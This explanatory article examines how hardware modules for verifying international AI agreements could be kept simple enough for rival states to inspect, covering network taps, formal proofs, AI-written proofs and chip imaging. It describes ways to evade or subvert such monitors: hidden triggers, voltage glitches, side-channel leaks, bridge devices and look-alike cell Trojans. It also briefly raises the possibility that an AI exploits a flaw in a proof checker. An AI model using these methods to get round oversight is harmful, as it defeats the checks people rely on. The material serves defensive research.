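# Designing AI governance hardware to be simple enough for rivals to verify

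## What is an AI governance module, and why would rivals need to inspect it?

An AI governance module is a device, separate from the AI chips it sits beside, that records, checks or restricts what those chips do under an agreement. Researchers have proposed such modules mainly for agreements between states. Developing the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count, locate and watch them, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. Rival states would not take each other's word for what a module contains, so each would need to inspect it. One proposal is to make the module simple enough for both sides to inspect completely, for instance by giving it very little logic, using an older manufacturing process, or building it from a reprogrammable chip.

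### A tap on the wire

Suppose two rival states agree to report every large AI training run on their territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, counts AI development as large when it uses thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. State A declares its runs. State B can see the size of A's data centres in satellite pictures and can perhaps estimate how much electricity they draw, but A could be using the same building to forecast the weather or to train a model it never declared.

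The agreement places a network tap on the network links beside A's accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as data centre GPUs. The tap copies the traffic on a data link for recording or checking. A is the host, the party whose chips the device monitors, and B is the verifier, the party that wants evidence of compliance. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state would be both host and verifier.

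Baker and colleagues sketch a tap that would produce evidence by logging a random sample of everything that enters and leaves the accelerators, including the small programs, called kernels, that they execute. Computers that both sides have secured would then re-run some of those programs, and the verifier would look for discrepancies between the log and the host's declaration. Sampling is hard to avoid because a link between servers carries on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and the links between individual accelerators are even faster.

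Another version never shows the verifier the traffic, only commitments to it. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that fixes data without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint. (If the data are easy to guess, the device has to mix in a secret random number first, or the verifier could hash its guesses and compare.) *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a scheme in which the host keeps the full record and the verifier receives only the commitments. The host later reveals the record inside a neutral data centre that both states have inspected, where software confirms the fingerprints and tests the record against the rules. With one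 32-byte hash for each gigabyte, a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second gives the verifier only 3,200 bytes a second.

### Two opposite fears

B fears that the device will let A cheat. A owns the building and has constant access to the device for years. A's engineers may also have helped design the device. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state under verification could influence the design of a sealed enclosure to make it vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. Once the enclosure was open, A might extract the secret key that the device uses to sign its records, then use the key to sign any record it liked.

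A has the opposite fear, that the module will spy on it or sabotage its work. The traffic on those links includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and traces of A's algorithms, so a tap with a hidden transmitter would be a very effective spying device. Petrie and Aarne describe an open form of sabotage, triggered by a signal or timer, and a quieter form in which the device introduces unpredictable errors that slow A's research. They compare the quieter form to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The potential harm is greater if the module can restrict the chips as well as record their traffic. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes an early design with a mechanism that permanently disables the chip after tampering, and it suggests using nanothermite, an incendiary.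 A host that accepted this design would have a small incendiary charge beside each of its accelerators, so it would want to be very sure what could ignite the charge.

Some safeguards reassure one side without disadvantaging the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host keep the devices off the internet, so that they cannot easily send secrets out and the verifier cannot signal to many of them at once. Tamper-evident seals reassure the verifier and reveal nothing about the host's work. But neither measure shows what the chip inside the device does. Each side would trust a chip it had made itself. Unless each installs its own device, they need a shared module, a single device that both trust, and both must be able to look inside it.

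### Three proposals

The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, dates from that August 2024 memo, which outlines a secure processor that sits in a tamper-detecting casing and applies rules several governments have jointly approved. Petrie and Aarne developed the idea in April 2025 in reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Their design pairs a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks its use against the rules, with a secure enclosure that protects against physical tampering.

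Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to be much easier to audit than an accelerator, because it can be smaller and slower and its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Outsiders could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. But the processor is simple only in comparison with an accelerator. The memo's aim is "maximum flexibility", so that governments can change the rules without changing the hardware, and that requires a processor able to run general-purpose programs. Ideally, Petrie and Aarne would also like it to keep pace with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, store months of logs and have its own cryptographic hardware. The flexibility also makes inspection harder, because inspectors would have to check the processor again whenever its software changed.

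Baker and colleagues include separate monitoring devices in a scheme with six layers of verification: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors (power meters, for example), whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want the taps and sensors to be identical for all parties, open-source, mutually vetted and "as simple as possible". They favour separate devices because makers of high-performance chips tend to sacrifice security for speed and early release, whereas a monitoring device can be designed mainly for security. Trust would come from scanning every device, taking a random sample apart and watching the factory. They say that these measures would be challenging, and that the most revealing taps would require redesigning the fast hardware right next to the accelerators.

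Harack and colleagues come closest to proposing the simple module, with narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres. They point out that a device that only senses or passes on data does not need the newest manufacturing technology, so rivals might make it together in an older factory, or test it after manufacture. They think separate devices of this sort might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. Several months seems optimistic to me, given the open questions Harack and colleagues list, which include whether both sides could trust any network hardware fast enough for the job.

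No international agreement in force required such a module as of April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. It found that international proposals were still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The mechanisms that treaty verification most needs were the least mature. Domestic rules relied on self-reporting. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but no independent device checks the developer's count.

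### What is inside the box

A module's designers can choose between two broad kinds of chip, ASICs and FPGAs. The factory permanently fixes an ASIC's function. An FPGA contains generic logic blocks, and its owner sets its function after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Either kind can hold a processor, which runs software, or fixed-function logic, which does one task without software.

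A chip's process node is the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. Leading accelerators are made on the newest nodes and have tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. A trailing node is an older process that many factories can run, which here means roughly 28 nm and above.

Both states worry about a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. How much they have to search for one depends on the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In the opening case, it includes the tap's chip, any software on it, its store of secret keys and the seal on the box. It need not include A's accelerators, because a well-placed tap can accurately record what an accelerator sends even if the accelerator is compromised.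 Much of the appeal of a separate device is that inspectors can skip the most complicated chips in the building and concentrate on a smaller one.

### From specification to installed device

Engineers produce a chip in stages, and an inspector has to follow all of them: agreed specification, design code, list of gates, layout, manufactured die, package, and installed device. Most checks compare one stage with the one before, so a die can match its layout perfectly and still be compromised if somebody corrupted the design code.

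The specification is the written statement of what the device must do, including the cryptography it uses. The agreed specification can itself contain a flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A chip that faithfully implemented a weakened standard would pass every later inspection. The paper proposes that rivals justify each design choice to one another in detail, so that a choice with no good technical reason stands out.

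Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits. Someone could add a few lines that compare the traffic with a secret 128-bit value and stop the logging when that value appears. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, since trying all 2^128 possible values at a billion random trials a second would take about 10^22 years. Inspectors therefore have to read the code or use formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the design meets its written specification. Rival states can't rely on the designer being honest, although Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often trust the designer but not the manufacturer.

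Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A doctored translation program could insert gates that are not in the code. Rerunning the translation on trusted computers and comparing the results could reveal the extra gates, but Baker and colleagues warn that the programs do not always give the same output twice, and that designing a single modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

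The next step is the layout, the geometric plan of every shape on every layer of the chip. Software assembles most of it from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts that each perform one small logic function. The risk at this stage is that someone could add a component that is not a logic gate, such as a tiny capacitor that slowly charges when a nearby wire switches often and then flips a stored bit. The capacitor would not appear in the list of gates, so an inspector has to confirm that the layout contains the listed gates and no extra analogue components.

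The factory turns the layout into a die, the piece of silicon in the chip. A corrupt factory could use altered masks, the stencils that print the pattern, to produce a die that differs from the approved layout. Inspectors can strip a die layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM imaging), but this destroys the chip, so the chips that go into service are never the ones they examined. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that approval rules and routine tests would normally alert many people in a chip company to a changed mask. This offers some protection against a rogue engineer, but probably much less against a government that can give the whole company orders.

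The die then goes into a package, the housing that connects it to the circuit board. The package may hold more than the inspectors expect, such as a second die with a radio transmitter or extra memory. Harack and colleagues argue that miniaturisation generally favours whoever is hiding something, since confirming that no transmitter exists requires an exhaustive search.

Finally, workers install the module, and even a flawless one can then be bypassed or attacked. The host could run an extra cable around the tap, or add what Petrie and Aarne call bridge devices, which secretly join clusters that are supposed to be separate. It could also attack the module directly with a voltage glitch, disturbing the power supply at the exact moment when the module checks the signature on its software. An unprotected module then accepts software that nobody authorised.

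Semiconductor companies can already reconstruct a circuit from a die, which they do to analyse failures and fight patent cases. But Baker and colleagues list the full comparison of a scanned layout with the design code as an unsolved research problem.

### The assumed adversary

All of this assumes that the opponent is a state with the best cyber and chip-making skills that wants to avoid being caught. Petrie and Aarne call this a covert adversary. They expect that such a state could put hundreds of specialists on the task and could plant weaknesses while taking part in the design. The term applies to the verifier as well as the host, since a verifier that hid spying equipment in a treaty device would also want to avoid being caught.

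An adversary that wants to stay hidden has fewer options, and the proposals differ on how much to rely on that. The 2024 memo requires that no technically viable way around the check exist. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard, as in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Petrie and Aarne would settle for ensuring that a violator loses more than it gains. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but it is a poor one because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a party to that treaty. A state willing to break the agreement openly is a problem mostly for modules meant to restrict the chips, because a module that only records has done its job once the violation is public.

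The number of devices an adversary has to corrupt also matters. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while escaping limits on chip use could mean altering thousands or millions. Suppose inspectors tear down 300 of 10,000 installed modules at random. If the host has altered 100 of the 10,000, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they recognise an alteration when they see it. If the verifier has planted a single spying device, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent. Random sampling therefore addresses B's fear of altered modules much better than A's fear of spying. One teardown could expose a Trojan in the common design, though, because every module would carry it. A has to guard against a single doctored unit by watching the factory, scanning every device on arrival and leaving it no way to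 send anything out.

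## Is a smaller design easier to check, and can it be proved correct?

Tearing a module down only helps inspectors who know what a correct one should contain, so both states have to examine and approve the whole design before anyone manufactures it. The standard advice for making that possible is to keep the design small. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computer security, the first of which is economy of mechanism. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching it in *CSE 127* as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible."

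Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning suits a device shared by rivals fairly well. People usually don't try to break into a system during normal use, so a mistake that would let them in can go unnoticed. Somebody therefore has to read the software line by line and physically examine the hardware, which they held works only if the design is small and simple. They also wanted designs to be open, partly so that sceptical users could check the system themselves.

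Applied to a shared module, the argument runs like this:

1. A hidden function does not show up in ordinary use or ordinary testing.
2. Each state therefore has to examine the entire design, because it cannot take the other's word for any part of it.
3. The work of examining a design grows with the amount of logic in it.
4. Beyond some size, neither state can finish that work with the experts and time it has.
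5. A module below that size can still do something useful for the agreement.
6. The chip in the data centre matches the design that the states examined.

If all six premises hold, the states should build the smallest module that does the job. The hidden 128-bit trigger described earlier is good evidence that testing alone is not enough, and the states' rivalry completes the case for a full examination. The claim that the work grows with the amount of logic is more open to doubt. A computer-checked proof can cover a design that no person could read, so if such proofs come to take little effort to produce, a large module might be nearly as easy to approve as a small one. "Simple" is also vague. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* condenses economy of mechanism to the claim that a simpler design is "easier to test and validate", but rivals need a design that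 they can check completely.

### Few gates, few states, few outputs

A module can be simple because it has few gates, few reachable states or few permitted outputs. A gate is a circuit that computes one logical operation, such as AND. A state is everything the module's memory holds at one moment, and it is reachable if the module can get into it after being switched on. The permitted outputs are the different messages the module can send out in a given time.

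Three small designs show how far apart these properties can be.

| Design | Gates and memory cells | Reachable states | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit counter that reports its count at every tick | about 200 | 2^64 | 64 bits a tick |
| Circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and has no memory | about 6,000 | 1 | 64 bits per multiplication |
| Small processor with 64 kilobytes of memory, connected only to a lamp that it can switch once a day | tens of thousands, plus the memory | up to 2^524,288 | 1 bit a day |

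The counter is tiny, but nobody could test it exhaustively, because it would take 585 years to pass through all its states at a billion ticks a second. An engineer can still understand it in a minute because every bit follows the same rule. The multiplier has thirty times as many parts but no memory, so it cannot contain a timer or respond to a sequence of inputs. It could still contain a Trojan that reacts to one particular pair of numbers, and trying every pair at a billion a second would also take 585 years.

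Inspectors could know how much a processor can leak without understanding anything about how it works. If its only output is a lamp that conveys one bit a day, it can send out 3,650 bits in ten years, which is enough for 28 secret keys of 128 bits but far too little for the weights of an AI model. This limit holds only if nobody can read the processor's power use or radio emissions. It reassures a host that fears spying, but it doesn't help the verifier, because the processor could still switch the lamp on when it should be off.

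The best kind of simplicity depends on what each side fears. Having fewer gates helps inspectors who have to compare a chip with its layout. Having fewer reachable states helps with exhaustive testing, and a narrow output protects the host's secrets even if the examination missed something.

The tap that sends out only commitments is an awkward case because its output, 3,200 bytes a second, is not narrow. But the host keeps the full record, so it can recompute every hash and block any that doesn't match before it leaves the building. This works only if the host supplies the secret random numbers that the tap mixes into the hashes. A tap that picked its own could use them to encode a message in the hashes. Limiting the tap's freedom to choose what it sends therefore matters much more than limiting the volume.

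### Proving a toy module correct

Formal verification is easiest to follow in a very small example. Suppose a module may approve five jobs and must then refuse any more. It has a request wire, a reset wire, an approval wire and three memory cells. Together, the cells can hold a count from 0 to 7.

The specification is one sentence: after a reset, the module never approves more than five jobs. An engineer then writes the design code. At each clock tick, if the reset wire is on, the module sets the count to 0 and approves nothing. Otherwise, if the request wire is on and the count is below 5, it approves the job and adds 1 to the count. In any other case it does nothing.

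Next, software turns the code into a mathematical model, which gives the approval signal and the next count for each combination of current count and inputs. Three memory cells can hold eight different counts and two input wires allow four combinations, so the model has 32 cases.

The specification refers to the number of jobs approved since the last reset, but no variable in the model is defined as that number. The engineer therefore adds a tally, *a*, which exists only in the proof. It returns to 0 at a reset and rises by 1 with each approval. The engineer must then prove that *a* never exceeds 5.

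The proof uses induction to show that *a* always equals the count and that the count is never above 5, which is slightly stronger than the original claim. Both statements are true just after a reset, when *a* and the count are 0. Suppose both are true at some tick. If the module approves a job, the count must have been below 5, so *a* and the count rise together and reach 5 at most. If it approves nothing, either both stay where they are or a reset returns both to 0. Therefore both statements hold at every later tick, and the module never approves a sixth job.

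A computer could reach the same result by brute force, since only six of the eight counts are reachable. Brute force would be impractical for a 64-bit counter with a limit of a quadrillion jobs, but the induction would barely change. How hard a design is to prove correct depends on its regularity as well as its size, which is one reason not to judge that difficulty by the number of gates or states alone.

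The last step checks that the gate list matches the design code from which software produced it. An equivalence checker gives both versions the same inputs and the same stored count, then searches for a case where their outputs or next counts differ. It can try all 32 cases for the toy module, but for a larger design it uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas without trying every value. If a doctored translation program had added the 128-bit trigger, a solver would probably find it quickly, because the gates that test for the secret value are in the list and the solver can work backwards from them.

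The proof relies on a model in which memory cells change only as the design specifies, and an attacker can break that assumption. Suppose the engineer had written "if the count is not 5" instead of "if the count is below 5". The proof would still hold, because the count climbs from 0 to 5 and stops. Now suppose an attacker uses a voltage glitch to flip one memory cell, changing the count from 5 to 7. The original module refuses the next job, since 7 is not below 5. The altered module approves it, its count rolls over to 0, and it approves five more. A glitch that lowered the count would defeat both modules, even though both have valid proofs.

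### From login tokens to an operating system kernel

Researchers have already proved that devices of roughly the right size are correct. In 2022 Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT presented Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are devices that store secret keys and use them without revealing them. One of their examples, which generates one-time login codes, consists of 2,950 lines of Verilog, a hardware description language, and 360 lines of software. Its specification is ten lines long, not counting the definition of the code-generating algorithm.

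The proof covers hardware and software together. It shows that someone watching the device's wires at every clock tick learns only what the specification allows, which rules out leaks through timing. In 2024 a successor called Parfait extended the method to a device that signs certificates. The device runs on Ibex, the small processor in the open-source security chip OpenTitan. Its design has 13,500 lines of Verilog and 2,300 lines of software, while its specification has only 40 lines.

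This is very close to what a host wants from a tap. Two suspicious governments could discuss 40 lines in an afternoon, though agreeing on them might well take longer. A tap would have to handle far more traffic than a device that signs certificates, but the results suggest that a small module can be proved correct even if it is not fixed-function logic.

A fixed-function tap has no operating system, so it avoids some faults that a processor can have. Vijayaraghavan's *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* describes work at Google on CHERIoT, a small processor that isolates pieces of software from one another. He had a formal specification of its instructions, but the processor itself and the proof of its correctness were still in progress. Its small operating system also had known faults in how it turns off interrupts so that certain operations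 can finish undisturbed. It sometimes did this more often than necessary and sometimes not safely enough.

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving a design correct was the effort required. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification says. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Each specialist therefore verified about 435 lines of code per year. For CompCert, a verified compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight lines of proof to one of code. The seL4 figures make a strong case for minimal logic, since removing half the code from a design of that size would save ten person-years of skilled work,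 assuming that effort grows in proportion to code size.

### AI-written proofs

Formal verification took much less work in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

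The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted those tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

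The properties were modest, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them as guarantees that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. A network tap could meet these guarantees and still fail to log half the traffic.

In November, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further. It used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in the machine code of its reference implementation, including authentication and forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. These properties are much closer to what a treaty would need, because they concern what an adversary can learn or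 forge.

AI has made less visible progress in verifying hardware than software. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, survey the field and try an automated workflow on the block of an open-source Nvidia accelerator that receives configuration requests. The AI identified what needed protecting, proposed an attack and wrote the tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached the accelerator's internal units without any check on who had sent them. They caution that this finding applies only to the block on its own, and insist that engineers back up AI output with simulation evidence and formal reasoning. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions that the AI company Harmonic already verifies hardware designs as well as C programs. Hardware's lag behind software may not last, since logic gates follow much simpler rules than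 a modern processor and its operating system do.

### Does cheap proof make minimal logic unnecessary?

It weakens the argument, because nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI can produce any amount of nonsense without doing harm, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that engineers have verified. State B could likewise accept a proof written by rival state A's AI if B ran it through its own checker. This would work even if B's AI were much weaker than A's.

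The proofs are too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but few people need to read them, because a reader who trusts the checker only has to understand the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line.

A security device has no such famous one-line statement. The 6.5 million lines about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines that Chaudhuri and colleagues had to trust, consisting of the specifications and a mathematical description of the processor's instructions. A mistake in those lines could make the whole proof worthless. The AI wrote the proof, but a sceptical government would still have to read the 26,000 lines, which are three times as long as the entire seL4 kernel.

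Verifying compiled code helps shrink the part of a system that must be trusted without proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that a proof about the compiled program does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Keles agrees but calls the remaining trusted surface "still huge", because it includes models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

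With fixed-function logic, the states have much less to read and agree on before a proof begins. A circuit compiles to a list of gates, and each standard cell can be described by a short truth table or a rule for one memory cell. A proof about the gate list needs a few dozen of these descriptions and the specification, but no description of an instruction set or operating system. This seems to be the best remaining argument for minimal logic at the design stage.

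The flexible modules are at the opposite extreme. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, one of the people behind the idea, expects AI to make proofs much easier and lists what such a module should guarantee. The owner must be able to trust that no future software update will let an authority covertly read the owner's data. The authority must be able to trust that the owner cannot run forbidden computations, even with covert help from a foreign government. Governments should be able to change the rules about every ten minutes, change who has the power to change them, and permanently give up some options.

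An AI might well prove all this for a particular device, but the states would first have to define "covertly" and specify who counts as the authority after several rounds of amendments and what happens if an update arrives during a computation. Every feature adds clauses to the specification, and a rival has a motive to look for a clause it can exploit later. The states would have much less to negotiate if the module only hashed traffic.

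### What a proof leaves open

The toy module's specification limits the host to five approvals after a reset, so a host that can reach the reset wire can get five more whenever it likes. The proof is valid, but the property the engineer proved doesn't rule this out.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification and an accurate model becomes the bottleneck. One example starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) An AI system that translates mathematics into formal statements declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition could never hold, and the false statement became provable. The paper also cites an agent for which 89.5 per cent of formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5 per cent were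 faithful to the original meaning.

Models of software can go wrong in the same way. When a benchmark team asked Claude to model a specific database program, it produced roughly the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but barely resembled the actual code. These errors were all accidental, but in a treaty negotiation one side could word a specification badly on purpose.

The states could guard against a flawed specification in two ways. Each could write its own specification without seeing the other's, and the design would have to satisfy both. Each could also plant faults in copies of the design, for instance by raising the limit from five to six, and confirm that the proof then fails. If a faulty copy still passes, the specification is too weak. Both methods are much easier with a short specification, but neither would have revealed the problem with the reset wire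 unless somebody thought to ask who controls it.

Bought-in circuit blocks leave another gap in a proof. Chip designers often buy memory arrays, clock generators and high-speed transceivers as finished layouts, and the suppliers may keep the contents confidential. A proof can only assume that such a block behaves as documented. A small module can avoid some of these blocks, for example by building its memory from standard cells. But a tap on a data-centre link needs very fast transceivers, whose analogue circuits a digital proof does not cover. These transceivers may be the hardest part of a tap to simplify.

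An ordinary proof also doesn't cover side channels, which are leaks through physical effects such as power use and radio emissions. A signing circuit can be logically correct and still draw slightly more current when a bit of its secret key is 1. The host supplies the electricity, so it is well placed to measure this. Knox and Parfait cover timing, tick by tick, but not power. Davidad considers bug-free software clearly achievable but is less sure about protecting hardware from electromagnetic and physical attack. He suggests surrounding the device with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to mask leaks. OpenNET notes that Anthropic's proofs don't cover abnormal behaviour of real hardware. A proof about a design applies to the manufactured chip only if the two match, and somebody has to examine chips to establish that.

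### Two sets of tools on one design

Chip-design software is an attractive place to hide a Trojan because almost nobody reads its output. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a back door to a login program. The compiler also inserted the same trick into any new compiler it built, so reading the source code would reveal nothing. A doctored chip-design program could add a Trojan to a gate list in much the same way. Commercial tools won't reassure everyone, since a few large suppliers dominate the market and the leading two are American.

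Rivals can deal with most of this by each translating the design themselves. They first agree on the design code and record its hash. Each state then runs the same version of an open-source translation program on its own computers, with identical settings, and they compare the two gate lists bit by bit. They would have to choose a program whose output does not vary between runs, or fix its random choices in advance. If the lists still differ, one side may have a doctored copy of the program.

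Identical lists do not prove that the program is clean, because both copies could contain the same Trojan. So each state also runs an equivalence checker that it wrote or chose itself to compare the gate list with the design code. It can also repeat the proof of the security property directly on the gate list, so it no longer has to trust the translation program. Different translation programs are unlikely to produce the same list, since there are many ways to build one function out of gates, but an equivalence checker can handle the differences. B never has to trust A's tools, because a Trojan that A planted in the shared program would have to get past a checker that B controls.

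Proof checkers should be treated the same way. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. But Keles reports that people who discuss new proofs in Lean, the language used for the Signal and Fermat proofs, now consider whether an AI could have exploited a flaw in the checker. Running every proof through two independently written checkers would be an easy precaution.

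Equivalence checking can still miss added gates that leak a secret key through the chip's power use. An attacker could add a chain of gates that switches whenever a key bit is 1 and whose output connects to nothing. The module's outputs are unchanged, so the two versions count as equivalent, but the extra switching shows up in the power supply and reveals the key. The states could forbid any gate that has no path to an output. A more careful attacker would then connect the chain so that its effect on the output cancels out, and finding it would also require a search for redundant gates.

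A small gate count makes it easier for a government to repeat the design steps with tools it has built itself. Few governments would want to do this for a modern chip, because it takes so much computing power. A module with tens of thousands of gates can go through the same steps on a desktop computer, probably in minutes. Its designers can also turn off the most complex optimisations, which make a gate list hard to compare with its source, if they accept a somewhat larger and slower circuit.

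## Do older manufacturing processes make a chip easier to check?

Older processes generally make a chip easier to check. Inspectors have to compare finished chips with the approved layout, and older processes produce larger features, which are easier to photograph and harder to mistake for one another. But moving to the next older process doesn't always help, and some changes to a chip barely show up in photographs whichever process is used.

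### From a chip to a list of cells

Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and dissolve or mill away each package to reach the die, which has its transistors at the bottom and layers of wiring on top. To check the wiring, they polish or etch the die from the top and image each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Identifying only the standard cells takes much less work, because inspectors can thin the die from the back until the undersides of the cells are visible.

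Each photograph covers a tiny area, so even a die of one or two square millimetres takes thousands of them. Software stitches the photographs together, but small stitching errors distort the combined image, so the software must stretch it to line up with the layout file, which gives the position and type of every cell. The software can then cut out an image of each cell and test whether it matches the type listed in the file.

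Most of these tests rely on vias, the metal plugs that connect one layer of a chip to the next. Vias show up as bright dots, and most types of cell have their own pattern of dots. A layout also has filler cells between the working cells. Filler cells do nothing and normally contain no vias, so a dot where the layout shows filler suggests that somebody has added a cell. To find replaced cells, the software compares each cell with a reference image of its type. A cell labelled NAND is suspect if it looks different from the other NANDs.

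Inspectors need the approved layout for comparison. *ZTEE*, an article on secure chips by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, points out that comparing chips only with one another cannot reveal a Trojan that all of them share.

### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Most later work builds on an experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips that Moos had designed, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each file then differed from its chip in ten places. In four, the chip had a cell that the file did not show, and in six it had a different cell. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

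| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all replaced cells at 28 nm. They also raised 517 false alarms, one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells. Dirt is a bigger problem on newer nodes, because a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm.

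The searchers found all 18 replaced cells across the three older chips. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that misses 15 per cent of replacements would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 18.

The older chips were harder to handle in some ways. The 90 nm chip produced many more false alarms than the 65 nm and 40 nm chips. It also needed three times as much imaging per cell as the 28 nm chip, because its cells are seven times as large. At these rates, photographing a module with 50,000 cells would take about four hours at 90 nm and a little over one hour at 28 nm. Both times are short because the module is small. The older node gives a more reliable answer but adds a few hours of imaging.

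### Cells that look alike

Moos placed his changes at random, which made the search easier than it would be against a real attacker, who would pick cells that are hard to tell apart. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) looked for such cells in the same photographs and asked whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from the cells themselves.

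For each type of cell, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, since a cell of another width would not fit in the original's place. They scored each pair by the share of vias that coincided. If 12 of 16 matched, the score was 0.75, and a score of 1 meant that the two patterns were identical.

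| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of all pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to those pairs | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |

Most of the gates that look alike produce opposite outputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. An inverter flips a signal, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. Swapping one gate in a pair for the other inverts the output without moving any wires. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs invisible inversions.

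The 28 nm cells clearly gave the worst results. Averaging had already removed the noise, so Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the design of the cells and that a better microscope would not solve it. They expect nodes newer than 28 nm to be even worse. This is plausible because tighter packing forces cells into more regular shapes, but they had only one set of cells from each node.

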